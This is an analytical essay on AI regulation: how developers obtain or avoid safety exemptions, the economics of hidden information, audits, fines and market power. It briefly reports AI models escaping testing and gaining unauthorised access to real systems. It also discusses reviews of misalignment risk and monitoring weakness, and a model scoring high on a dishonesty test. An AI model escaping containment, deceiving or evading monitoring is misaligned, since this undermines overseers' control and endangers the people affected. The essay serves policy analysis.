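Hume also considered whether society should give the most property to the most virtuous people, who would presumably do the most good with it. An all-knowing ruler could adopt such a rule, he wrote, but among humans it would destroy society, because merit is hard to see and people overrate their own. Hobbes made a related point about people who claim a natural right to rule because they are wiser. Even if people are unequal, he argued, those who consider themselves equals will make peace only on equal terms. Orrin is likewise unlikely to accept a rule that exempts Halden from inspection for being cleverer.

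Still, supervising everyone equally can waste effort. Suppose Halden and Orrin each release ten models a year, and 1% of Halden's models and 5% of Orrin's have a dangerous flaw. A regulator has time to inspect ten models a year, and always finds a flaw if there is one. If it inspects five from each company, it will catch an average of 0.3 flawed models a year. If it inspects only Orrin's, it will catch 0.5. People behind Rawls's veil would probably choose the second plan, since they could expect fewer disasters whoever they turned out to be. The regulator could also inspect two of Halden's models and eight of Orrin's, which would catch 0.42 and give it some chance of noticing if Halden became careless.

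Such a rule passes both of Hobbes's tests, because any rival can earn lighter inspection on the same terms and an outside inspector judges whether it has. An exemption based only on a company's claim to be competent fails both. Such claims look weaker after the Hugging Face break-in, especially as Fortune reported that Anthropic's models had also escaped from testing and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

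A clean record is also poor evidence about rare disasters. A developer with a 1% yearly chance of causing one has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without any. A developer with five times that risk still has a 60% chance. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to count near misses, such as escapes from testing, which the developers are usually the first to know about.

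## What happens when only the developer knows whether an exemption is safe

A developer learns about its own near misses long before any inspector does, and it can often choose whether to mention them. Economists distinguish two problems of this kind. Hidden information is something only one side knows before a deal, such as whether Halden's model has a dangerous flaw. Hidden action is something one side does after the deal that the other cannot observe, such as whether Halden keeps running the filter it promised in return for a shorter wait.

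Hidden action can occur without bad faith. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its past assessment of chemical and biological misuse for the worse. If a government had exempted Anthropic because of those filters, it would have relied on partly missing protection for eleven months, and Anthropic could not have warned it because the company was unaware of the gap.

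### Why a regulator might refuse everyone

Suppose many developers ask to skip the thirty-day test, and 80% of them have safe models. Exempting a safe model brings a benefit of 10 units, and exempting an unsafe one causes 100 units of harm. Each developer knows whether its model is safe, but the regulator does not.

If the regulator grants every request, the average result per applicant is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

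The regulator does better by refusing every applicant, which gives a payoff of 0. This hurts the four in five applicants whose models are safe, but an exemption is worth the risk only if the regulator is at least about 91% sure that the model is safe.

If an audit catches three quarters of the unsafe models, only 5% of all applicants receive an exemption they should not have. Averaged over all applicants, the safe models still add 8 units and the unsafe ones now subtract 5, for a net gain of 3.

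| What the regulator does | Result per applicant |
|---|---|
| Exempts everyone | −12 |
| Refuses everyone | 0 |
| Exempts those that pass the audit | +3 |
| Does the same, but the audit also fails 10% of safe models | +2.2 |
| Exempts exactly the safe ones | +8 |

These figures leave out the price of the audit. With the false alarms, an audit that cost more than 2.2 units per applicant would be worse than refusing everyone. Even without false alarms, the audit would need to catch more than 60% of unsafe models to be worth using.

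An exemption could also attract a higher share of unsafe developers, because a developer that expects to fail the test has more reason to avoid it than one that expects to pass. Economists call this adverse selection. If the share of unsafe applicants rose from 20% to 30%, the audit that yielded +3 would yield −0.5.

### Getting developers to reveal what they know

Economists who study regulation have looked for ways to get a company to reveal its private knowledge through its own choices, an approach they call screening. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), David Baron and Roger Myerson considered a monopolist that knows its costs and a regulator that does not. If the regulator asks about costs and allows a higher price to a company with higher costs, the company will exaggerate. Baron and Myerson showed how to combine prices and subsidies so that a company does best by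 telling the truth. Under this scheme, the regulator has to let a company with low costs keep some extra profit, because otherwise the company would pretend to have high costs.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added hidden action in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986). In their model, the regulator sees what a project finally cost but not how hard the company tried to cut costs. The regulator offers a choice of contracts. Under some, the company receives a fixed sum and keeps whatever it saves. Under others, the regulator reimburses more of the costs, so the company bears less risk but gains less from saving. An efficient company picks the fixed sum, which reveals that it is efficient.

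A regulator could offer developers a similar choice. Halden may take the thirty-day test, or skip it and leave a deposit of 20 units, which it loses if a later inspection finds that its model was unsafe. Suppose the exemption is worth 10 units to any developer, and the inspection is as accurate as the audit above, with the same rate of false alarms.

A developer with an unsafe model gains 10 units from the exemption but expects to lose 15 units of deposit (75% of 20), so it takes the test. A developer with a safe model expects to lose only 2 units to false alarms, so it skips the test. The regulator now gets the full +8 per developer, before inspection costs, because developers with unsafe models no longer apply for the exemption.

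This works only if developers know whether their models are safe. Suppose Halden doesn't know and, like everyone else, believes there is a 20% chance of a dangerous flaw. It expects to lose 4.6 units of deposit, so it takes the exemption, and so does every other developer in its position. The regulator is back at −12 per applicant.

A much larger deposit would stop anyone from applying. To make an unsafe developer expect to pay for the full 100 units of harm, the regulator would have to ask for about 133. A developer with a perfectly safe model would then expect to lose 13 units to false alarms, which is more than the exemption is worth. Better tests would help more than bigger penalties here. A deposit also does little about a catastrophe that happens before the inspection.

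A developer can also try to reveal its type unprompted, through what economists call a costly signal. Amodei made roughly this argument in an October 2026 reply, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic commercially, including biological filters so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point.

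A signal separates careful developers from careless ones only if the careless ones would find it too expensive to copy. Any company with strict filters loses customers, so Anthropic's filters are decent evidence that it will give up revenue for safety. They are much weaker evidence that its next model has no hidden flaw, because a company could give up the same revenue and still be wrong about its model.

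### Three disputes over whether a rule applied

Developers seldom have to persuade a regulator that an exemption is safe, because they interpret their own safety frameworks. Gallagher describes three cases in which a company concluded that one of its rules did not apply to a new model or had already been met.

The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated High for hacking ability. Gallagher argues that under the Preparedness Framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

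OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It says it has no robust way to evaluate that ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear.

Even if OpenAI was right about what it had meant, its reading is concerning because the safeguard depends on an ability the company cannot reliably measure, and it treated the lack of a measurement as a reason not to apply the safeguard. Anthropic, by contrast, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it knew whether the model needed them.

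Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model on 12 February 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

When asked whether it had published any safety evaluations for the Deep Think update, Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. This is an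 inference from the timing and the scores, and outsiders can't confirm it because only Google knows which model it was running.

xAI's rule was unusually precise. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the model was for coding, so the threshold did not apply. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

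xAI had little private knowledge to exploit in this dispute, since anyone could compare 71.9% with 50%. What it had was the power to decide what its rule covered after seeing the score. If the framework had excluded coding models from the start, people could at least have argued about that exclusion before xAI needed it. A published number therefore limits a company's room for interpretation only if the company also publishes which models the number is for. OpenAI and Google had more room, because the facts that would have settled their disputes were hard to measure or inside the company.

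### When an honest answer is expensive

Holden Karnofsky said that when Anthropic made such judgments under its old policy, there was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model crossed certain thresholds, the policy would have called for a slowdown that would have been ruinous for the business while competitors kept building. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic actually made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

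As with the monopolist, the people who know whether an exemption is safe work for the company that would lose out if they said it was not. This conflict of interest matters even if nobody lies, because tests for dangerous capabilities often give unclear results that somebody has to interpret.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy gives the company less reason to hide risks, because it can now report that a model is dangerous and carry on. As a result, its risk assessments will probably become more candid but matter less. Thezvi concludes that the policy's central principle is trust.

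Anthropic still has some incentive not to class a model as "highly capable" of automating AI research, because doing so can oblige it to delay or to accept outside review. The company has redefined the threshold twice since February, and concedes in the changelog that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". That may well be true, but a company that preferred not to cross the threshold would probably say the same, and outsiders would find it difficult to tell the difference.

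### When Anthropic must let outsiders check

Anthropic's main remedy for hidden information is the Risk Report. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to present its evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, describe its safeguards and how well they work, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports cover all publicly released models. They also cover unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally, if the company decides they pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already reported on.

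To deal with hidden action, Anthropic must describe cases where its safeguards departed from what it said in the previous report. About once a year, it also commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether the results were safe. Employees can report violations anonymously, and at least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report.

The public gets a redacted version. Anthropic may remove material to comply with the law, to protect trade secrets, public safety or people's privacy, or for other, unlisted reasons. It must disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. Disclosing redactions is better than omitting material silently, but a reader who sees that a paragraph about monitoring is missing cannot tell whether it would have been reassuring.

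Outside review is meant to fill that gap, but Anthropic must arrange one only if two conditions hold together:

- **The report covers a highly capable model.** Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.
- **The public version is significantly redacted.** This means that someone who read only that version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with Anthropic's conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make this finding.

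Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold, and the policy would not automatically require anyone outside the company to read the full version. Since April 2026, the Trust has had the power to ask for a review in any case, which is a real safeguard as long as the Trust knows when to ask.

The rules for conducting a compulsory review are stronger than the rule that decides when one is required. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. Anthropic shows them everything the law allows and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must say whether they agree with the redactions and whether the redacted material affects any of their disagreements. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

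Anthropic has invited reviewers in without waiting for these conditions to apply. But a company that volunteers for a review can also set its terms, as METR's experience in 2026 illustrates.

### What METR found behind the redactions

In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on an employee survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

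An exemption based on that report would have been safe, but the regulator would have granted it for bad reasons, because the same methods might have produced the same reassuring result for a more dangerous model.

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would have prevented one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

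Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the harm. METR's agreement rests mostly on the first argument, which will weaken as Anthropic's models improve.

The reviewers read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not change the overall verdict, which did not depend much on monitoring, but they would matter a great deal to a regulator deciding on an exemption. If Halden asked to skip a test on the grounds that it watched its models closely, a regulator who read only the public version of such a report would see support for the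 request and miss the examples that undermine it.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed no conclusions in response to its comments. Still, a veto right makes favourable reviews less informative in general, because the public may never learn about unfavourable ones.

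Anthropic gave METR better terms for a deeper investigation, which METR published in November. For about eleven weeks, METR analysed internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This time, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

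According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk, as well as the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Readers therefore know that they are missing something important, which is uncomfortable but much better than not knowing. METR also told readers whether it had left out anything important in an earlier pilot study of four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In that report, it said it had omitted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

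METR is fairly independent by the standards of the field. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though the companies it evaluates give it access to their models and free use of them. Most of what METR knows about a company still depends on that company's willingness to give it access.

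The size of the audit team may be a bigger limitation. In October, Anthropic announced that it would give a team from METR the same access as employees. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who welcomed the step but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank examiners, and Krell pointed out that large banks get teams of them. Six people with full access would have to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and they would miss things. They might not catch 60% of unsafe models, the share that makes an audit worthwhile in the earlier example.

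### Disclosure to rivals and disclosure to regulators

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013) gives a reason for developers not to publish everything. In the paper, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman present a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI system.

In the model, each team has a randomly assigned level of capability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of precaution. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance that its system causes a catastrophe is 1 minus its level of precaution. A team that took full precautions would cause no catastrophe but might lose.

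Suppose Halden has a capability of 1.6 and Orrin 1.5, both know this, and each thinks losing to the other would be as bad as a catastrophe. If Halden chose precautions of 0.3, its score would fall to 1.3, and Orrin could win by choosing anything less than 0.2. Halden can be sure of winning only if its precautions are no greater than its lead of 0.1. It therefore chooses 0.1 and wins, with a 90% chance of catastrophe.

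If neither team knew its own capability or its rival's, each would have to weigh a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly greater chance of ruining the victory. The table shows the result for two equally hostile teams whose capabilities can range from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
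| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

Knowing capability levels does harm here mainly because it reveals close races. If both teams know that Halden leads by a full point or more, Halden can take complete precautions and still win, but if the lead is tiny, it can take almost none. Teams in this model are always safest when they know neither level, but the order of the other two conditions can change. If the teams are less hostile and capability varies less, teams that know both levels can be safer than teams that know only their own.

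Real developers know something about each other's capabilities because they can try each other's released AI systems. The theoretical model also has no regulator, and its teams learn about each other's capabilities rather than each other's safeguards. It supports some caution about telling competitors exactly how close they are, but not secrecy in general.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the company's redactions in November made METR's work harder for others to check. But he defended them in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining what was driving the acceleration would show others how to go faster. He also said that the details were commercially sensitive. The two reasons are hard to separate, because a company protecting its lead would redact much the same passages as one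 trying to avoid speeding up the race.

Neither reason applies to disclosure to a regulator that can keep the information confidential. The regulator is not in the race, so learning that Halden leads by 0.1 gives it no reason to cut precautions and might give it a reason to make both teams wait. California's quarterly summaries of internal risks are already disclosures of this kind.

What a developer should disclose depends on who will read it. A regulator deciding on an exemption needs the test results, the near misses and the logs that show whether safeguards are running. Competitors could use evidence that Halden's safeguards work, since Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors depends on such evidence. They do not need to know how Halden trained its model. Halden could provide some of the evidence through a reviewer who sees the details and publishes only a verdict.

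Publishing only a conclusion can still reveal information to competitors. METR withheld the causes of Anthropic's acceleration but published its size, so OpenAI and Google now know roughly how fast a competitor is moving, which may push them to hurry. Lawmakers also gained one of the few outside measurements of how quickly the danger might grow, and on balance METR was probably right to publish it.

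One weakness of confidential disclosure is that the public must trust the regulator instead of the developer. Trusting the regulator is easier when the rules are public and only the evidence is secret. Because the White House has not published its framework, outsiders cannot check whether officials apply their own criteria consistently. A regulator could publish the criteria for exemptions, which developers received them and when they expire, without revealing anything that would help a rival build a faster model.

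## How market power affects who is exempted

A regulator might exempt a frontier developer's model despite knowing it is risky, because hospitals or ministries could not easily do without the developer. A developer can use this market power by threatening to withdraw a product, refusing to join a voluntary code, becoming a supplier that the government depends on, or providing expertise that lawmakers lack. But a developer that is larger or more advanced than its rivals can also face more demands than they do.

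### Threats to withdraw a product

In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner in charge, dismissed this as blackmail. Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 put duties on providers of general-purpose models anyway, and OpenAI stayed.

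OpenAI's threat to leave the EU was weak because leaving would have given up a large market to its rivals. A threat to hold back a single product is more believable. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, saying the rules were too unpredictable.

OpenAI's quieter lobbying may have achieved more than Altman's threat. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had told European officials a year earlier that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The European Parliament then declined to class general-purpose models as inherently high-risk and gave them a shorter list of duties. OpenAI had a decent argument, because the high-risk category covered particular uses and a general-purpose model has no single use.

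### Meta's refusal to sign the European code

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also shared some European companies' concern that the rules would hold back AI in Europe.

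Meta, which is outside the code, can use other methods of compliance, but it must still comply with the Act and has to explain more about how it does so. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that companies outside the code compare their own measures with the code's, point by point. It also tells them to expect more requests for access to their models, because the AI Office, which enforces these rules, will know less about what they do. A small company might sign just to avoid this work, but Meta can easily pay lawyers and engineers to do it. The Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only, so xAI must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

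Meta had still not signed when the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine these developers on 2 August 2026. Later that month, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. The Commission did not name the recipients.

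In October, however, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which their AI agents escaped control, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Both companies had signed the code. Meta had disclosed a similar escape but does not appear to have faced a publicly confirmed inquiry.

So signing did not spare OpenAI and Anthropic, and there is no public sign that refusing has hurt Meta. This is weak evidence of favouritism, since Meta may have received one of the requests whose recipients have not been named, and OpenAI's models caused the best-known incident. The inquiry could also narrow an exclusion that helps every frontier developer. Some lawyers think the Act does not cover models in testing, but a Commission official told reporters that it applies once such a model escapes and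 affects the EU market.

Meta released a new frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October without saying whether it would publish the weights. That decision probably does not determine Meta's obligations under the Act, because the exemptions for open models do not cover those with systemic risk, and a model this capable very likely counts as one. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, writes that the decision does determine them.

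Enforcement also depends on staff and politics. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and that the Commission had asked for 38 more. When the EU announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". An American developer's own power and that of its government may therefore both give it some protection from enforcement.

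### Lobbying with knowledge that lawmakers lack

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three co-authors published interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy about how this might happen. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems lawmakers consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and nine mentioned companies' control over information. The interviews record what experts suspected before any state had passed a frontier safety law, but they do not measure how much influence companies had.

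In California, Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required safety testing of some models before release. OpenAI and other large companies opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, after the technology industry lobbied them, and that provisions on safety and liability were traded away.

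Companies also influenced these laws without lobbying, by writing safety frameworks first. Gallagher argues that legislators had to build on the industry's approach to get anything passed, so the laws added penalties but left the content of the frameworks to the developers. Gallagher contrasts this with financial reporting, where a non-profit board of specialists under a federal regulator, rather than the company itself, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply.

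Even if AI changes too quickly for officials to write detailed standards, that alone does not justify letting each developer set its own. The accounting board also draws on experts, but they do not each write the rules for their own employer.

### When a fine becomes a price

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is very small for the largest developers. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in spring 2026 at nearly $20 billion, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes.

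*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes what can happen when a fine is too small. Several day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, began fining parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents eventually about doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, but once there was a fine, they treated lateness as a service they could buy.

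A developer could treat a penalty in the same way. Suppose Halden's published framework requires a risk assessment that would take three more weeks, and Halden would earn an extra $30 million by skipping the assessment and releasing its model. If there is a 50% chance that California finds out, the expected fine is $500,000. Even if Halden were certain to be caught, it would gain by breaking the rule, because the fine would be only $1 million. At a 50% chance of detection, only a fine of more than $60 million would deter it.

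The EU's fines are much larger. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. Even a 5% chance of that fine would cancel Halden's gain.

The effect of a fine depends both on its size and on whether the authority lets the conduct continue. If the authority takes the money and does nothing more, the company has in effect bought an exemption. The fine works less like a price if the authority can also order the company to stop, as the Commission can when it demands corrective measures. Bad publicity also hurts the company, and California could seek a separate penalty for each further violation.

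A flat maximum fine also makes this kind of exemption cheapest, relative to revenue, for the richest companies. California's maximum is a forty times larger share of revenue for a developer just over the state's $500 million threshold than for one with $20 billion. A fine set as a share of revenue avoids this.

### How a weak safety floor can make products less safe

Powerful developers can also gain when a rule binds their customers instead of them. OpenAI argued to European officials that the risk lay in how people used GPT-3, which pointed toward such a rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine how such rules can go wrong.

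Their model has a regulator, a developer of general-purpose AI, and a domain specialist that adapts the AI for a particular use. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to split the revenue from the finished product. The developer invests in safety first, and the specialist then adds to it. Either company can pull out if it would lose money, in which case both get nothing.

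Suppose Halden is the developer and Tarn adapts its model for hospitals. Each point of safety in the finished product brings in $1 million, because hospitals pay more for a safer product. Adding 10 points costs a company $1 million, adding 20 costs $4 million, and adding 50 costs $25 million, so each extra point costs more than the last. This is the main example of Laufer and colleagues, with their units multiplied by 100.

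| Rule | Split of revenue | Points Halden adds | Points Tarn adds | Final safety | Halden's profit | Tarn's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Equal | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75m | $18.75m |
| Tarn must reach 49 | Equal | 0 | 49 | 49 | $24.5m | $0.49m |
| Tarn must reach 49 | 88% to Halden | 24.5 | 24.5 | 49 | $37m | $0 |
| Halden must reach 50, and Tarn 100 | Equal | 50 | 50 | 100 | $25m | $25m |

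Without a rule, each company adds 25 points. If Halden added nothing, Tarn would still add only 25, so Halden would lose revenue. With a floor of 49, Tarn must reach 49 however little Halden adds. Halden therefore stops investing and leaves all the investment to Tarn. Tarn barely breaks even, but that is better than pulling out.

The product ends up slightly less safe than it would have been with no rule. With an equal split, any floor between 37.5 and 50 has this effect, and a floor of 37.5 reduces safety by a quarter. A floor below 37.5 changes nothing, because Halden would rather have the extra revenue from a safer product. A floor above 50 cannot make the product less safe, because Tarn has to exceed the old safety level or leave the market.

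Once they know the rule, the companies can also change how they split the revenue. If they choose the split that maximises their combined profit, Halden takes about 88% of the revenue and does half the work. Safety is again 49, and Tarn earns nothing.

Laufer and colleagues prove that if investment becomes more expensive in this way, some floor on the specialist alone backfires whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer has more bargaining power. It runs from 45 to 50 if Halden gets a fifth of the revenue, and from about 30 to 50 if Halden gets four fifths. A developer with more market power therefore has more opportunities to shift the work to its customers.

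Applying the rule to Halden as well removes the opportunity. In the last row of the table, Halden must bring its model to 50 and Tarn must bring the product to 100. Final safety doubles, and each company earns more than it did without a rule. The rule makes this result possible by letting each company rely on the other. A simple promise would not have been enough, because Tarn would have saved money by stopping early once Halden had invested.

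In a second version of the model, companies can invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues solved nearly 50,000 of these games and again found that weak floors backfired when they fell mainly on the specialist, while the rules that helped both companies constrained them about equally. When improving both qualities at once was especially expensive, a rule on the specialist alone led the developer to invest only in performance.

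The model supports a fairly narrow conclusion. A strong enough floor on Tarn raises safety even if Halden is exempt, so the model does not show that rules on uses are bad. It also assumes that Tarn can make up for anything Halden neglects. A hospital supplier can add checks on medical advice, but it cannot prevent Halden's model from escaping during training, so the case for binding frontier developers is stronger than the model implies. But the model has only one general-purpose developer. If Tarn could switch to a safer one, Halden would have less freedom to cut back on safety.

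### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

Laufer and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. A less flattering explanation is that a large company can afford to comply with rules that are too expensive for its smaller rivals.

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI had not supported the law until after Newsom signed it. The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

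OpenAI said it wanted to raise standards across the industry. It could point to the Hugging Face break-in, which had not triggered any duty of disclosure in California. Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's conduct over the bill, found the company's account of its past support "a little funny" but welcomed the request. He wrote that many policymakers are still new to the idea that a model can be dangerous before release.

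*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the main objection. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra staff and technology could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had itself warned in its 2025 letter to Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs that young firms often cannot. OpenAI has also said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

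The moat objection is about costs that do not grow with a company's size. If monitoring costs any frontier developer $60 million a year, that is 0.3% of revenue for one with $20 billion and 10% for one with $600 million. OpenAI would also benefit because it had already started paying for monitoring, and a legal duty would remove the advantage of rivals that had not.

Neither benefit makes the proposal bad. Kimura himself said that the safeguards might be necessary as well as convenient for OpenAI. California could also limit the damage to competition by applying the new duties only to large developers, as it already does with the requirement to publish frameworks. Start-ups would then be exempt until their revenue passed $500 million. But if a small company trains a model that can hack its way out of a test, subsidising the monitoring would make more sense than exempting the company because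 of its size.

### Governments that depend on the leading developers

A government that relies on a few suppliers may hesitate to slow them down. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has given officials a reason to hesitate. He expects persistent attacks by AI systems, many of them using open Chinese models only months behind the frontier, and says defenders will need "really superior models". But he also wants mandatory national safety standards that include a way to pause development.

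The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 tested how much protection such dependence gives. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, in effect demanding an exemption from Anthropic's safety rules.

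The Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. It also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would restrict its role in defence contracts. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory because they implied Claude was both essential and a danger. When Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, he gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Within about a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work.

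The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic therefore gained the company some time but not the terms it wanted, largely because the Pentagon could turn to other developers. The designation led to two court cases with different results. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

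Under the de facto licensing scheme that ARI described, the administration held back Anthropic's strongest models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June. The scheme applied only to the leaders. Developers with weaker models could release them as usual, so in practice they were exempt. That may well have been sensible, because the government was worried about hacking ability and the models it held back had the most. But no statute sets the criteria, so a company may fear that officials will also consider whether they like the company.

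### Telling influence from a good argument

It is hard to prove that market power caused any of these results, because powerful companies are sometimes right. SB 53's weaker terms, for example, followed both lobbying and a report from experts whom Newsom had asked for advice. The report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The lobbyists and the experts both favoured something close to the final law, so it is impossible to tell from its content which group had more influence.

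If large developers get the exemptions they request more often than small ones do, they might have more influence, or they might make better requests because they can afford more tests and better lawyers. Expertise makes these explanations especially hard to separate, because a company's knowledge both improves its argument and makes officials depend on the company.

The evidence that market power affects exemptions would be stronger if officials had accepted an argument from a large company after rejecting it from a small one, or had granted an exemption for a stated reason they knew to be false. None of the cases in which a developer sought lighter rules clearly fits either description. The California court's finding of retaliation comes closest to direct evidence that power rather than merit decided a case, although the power was the government's.

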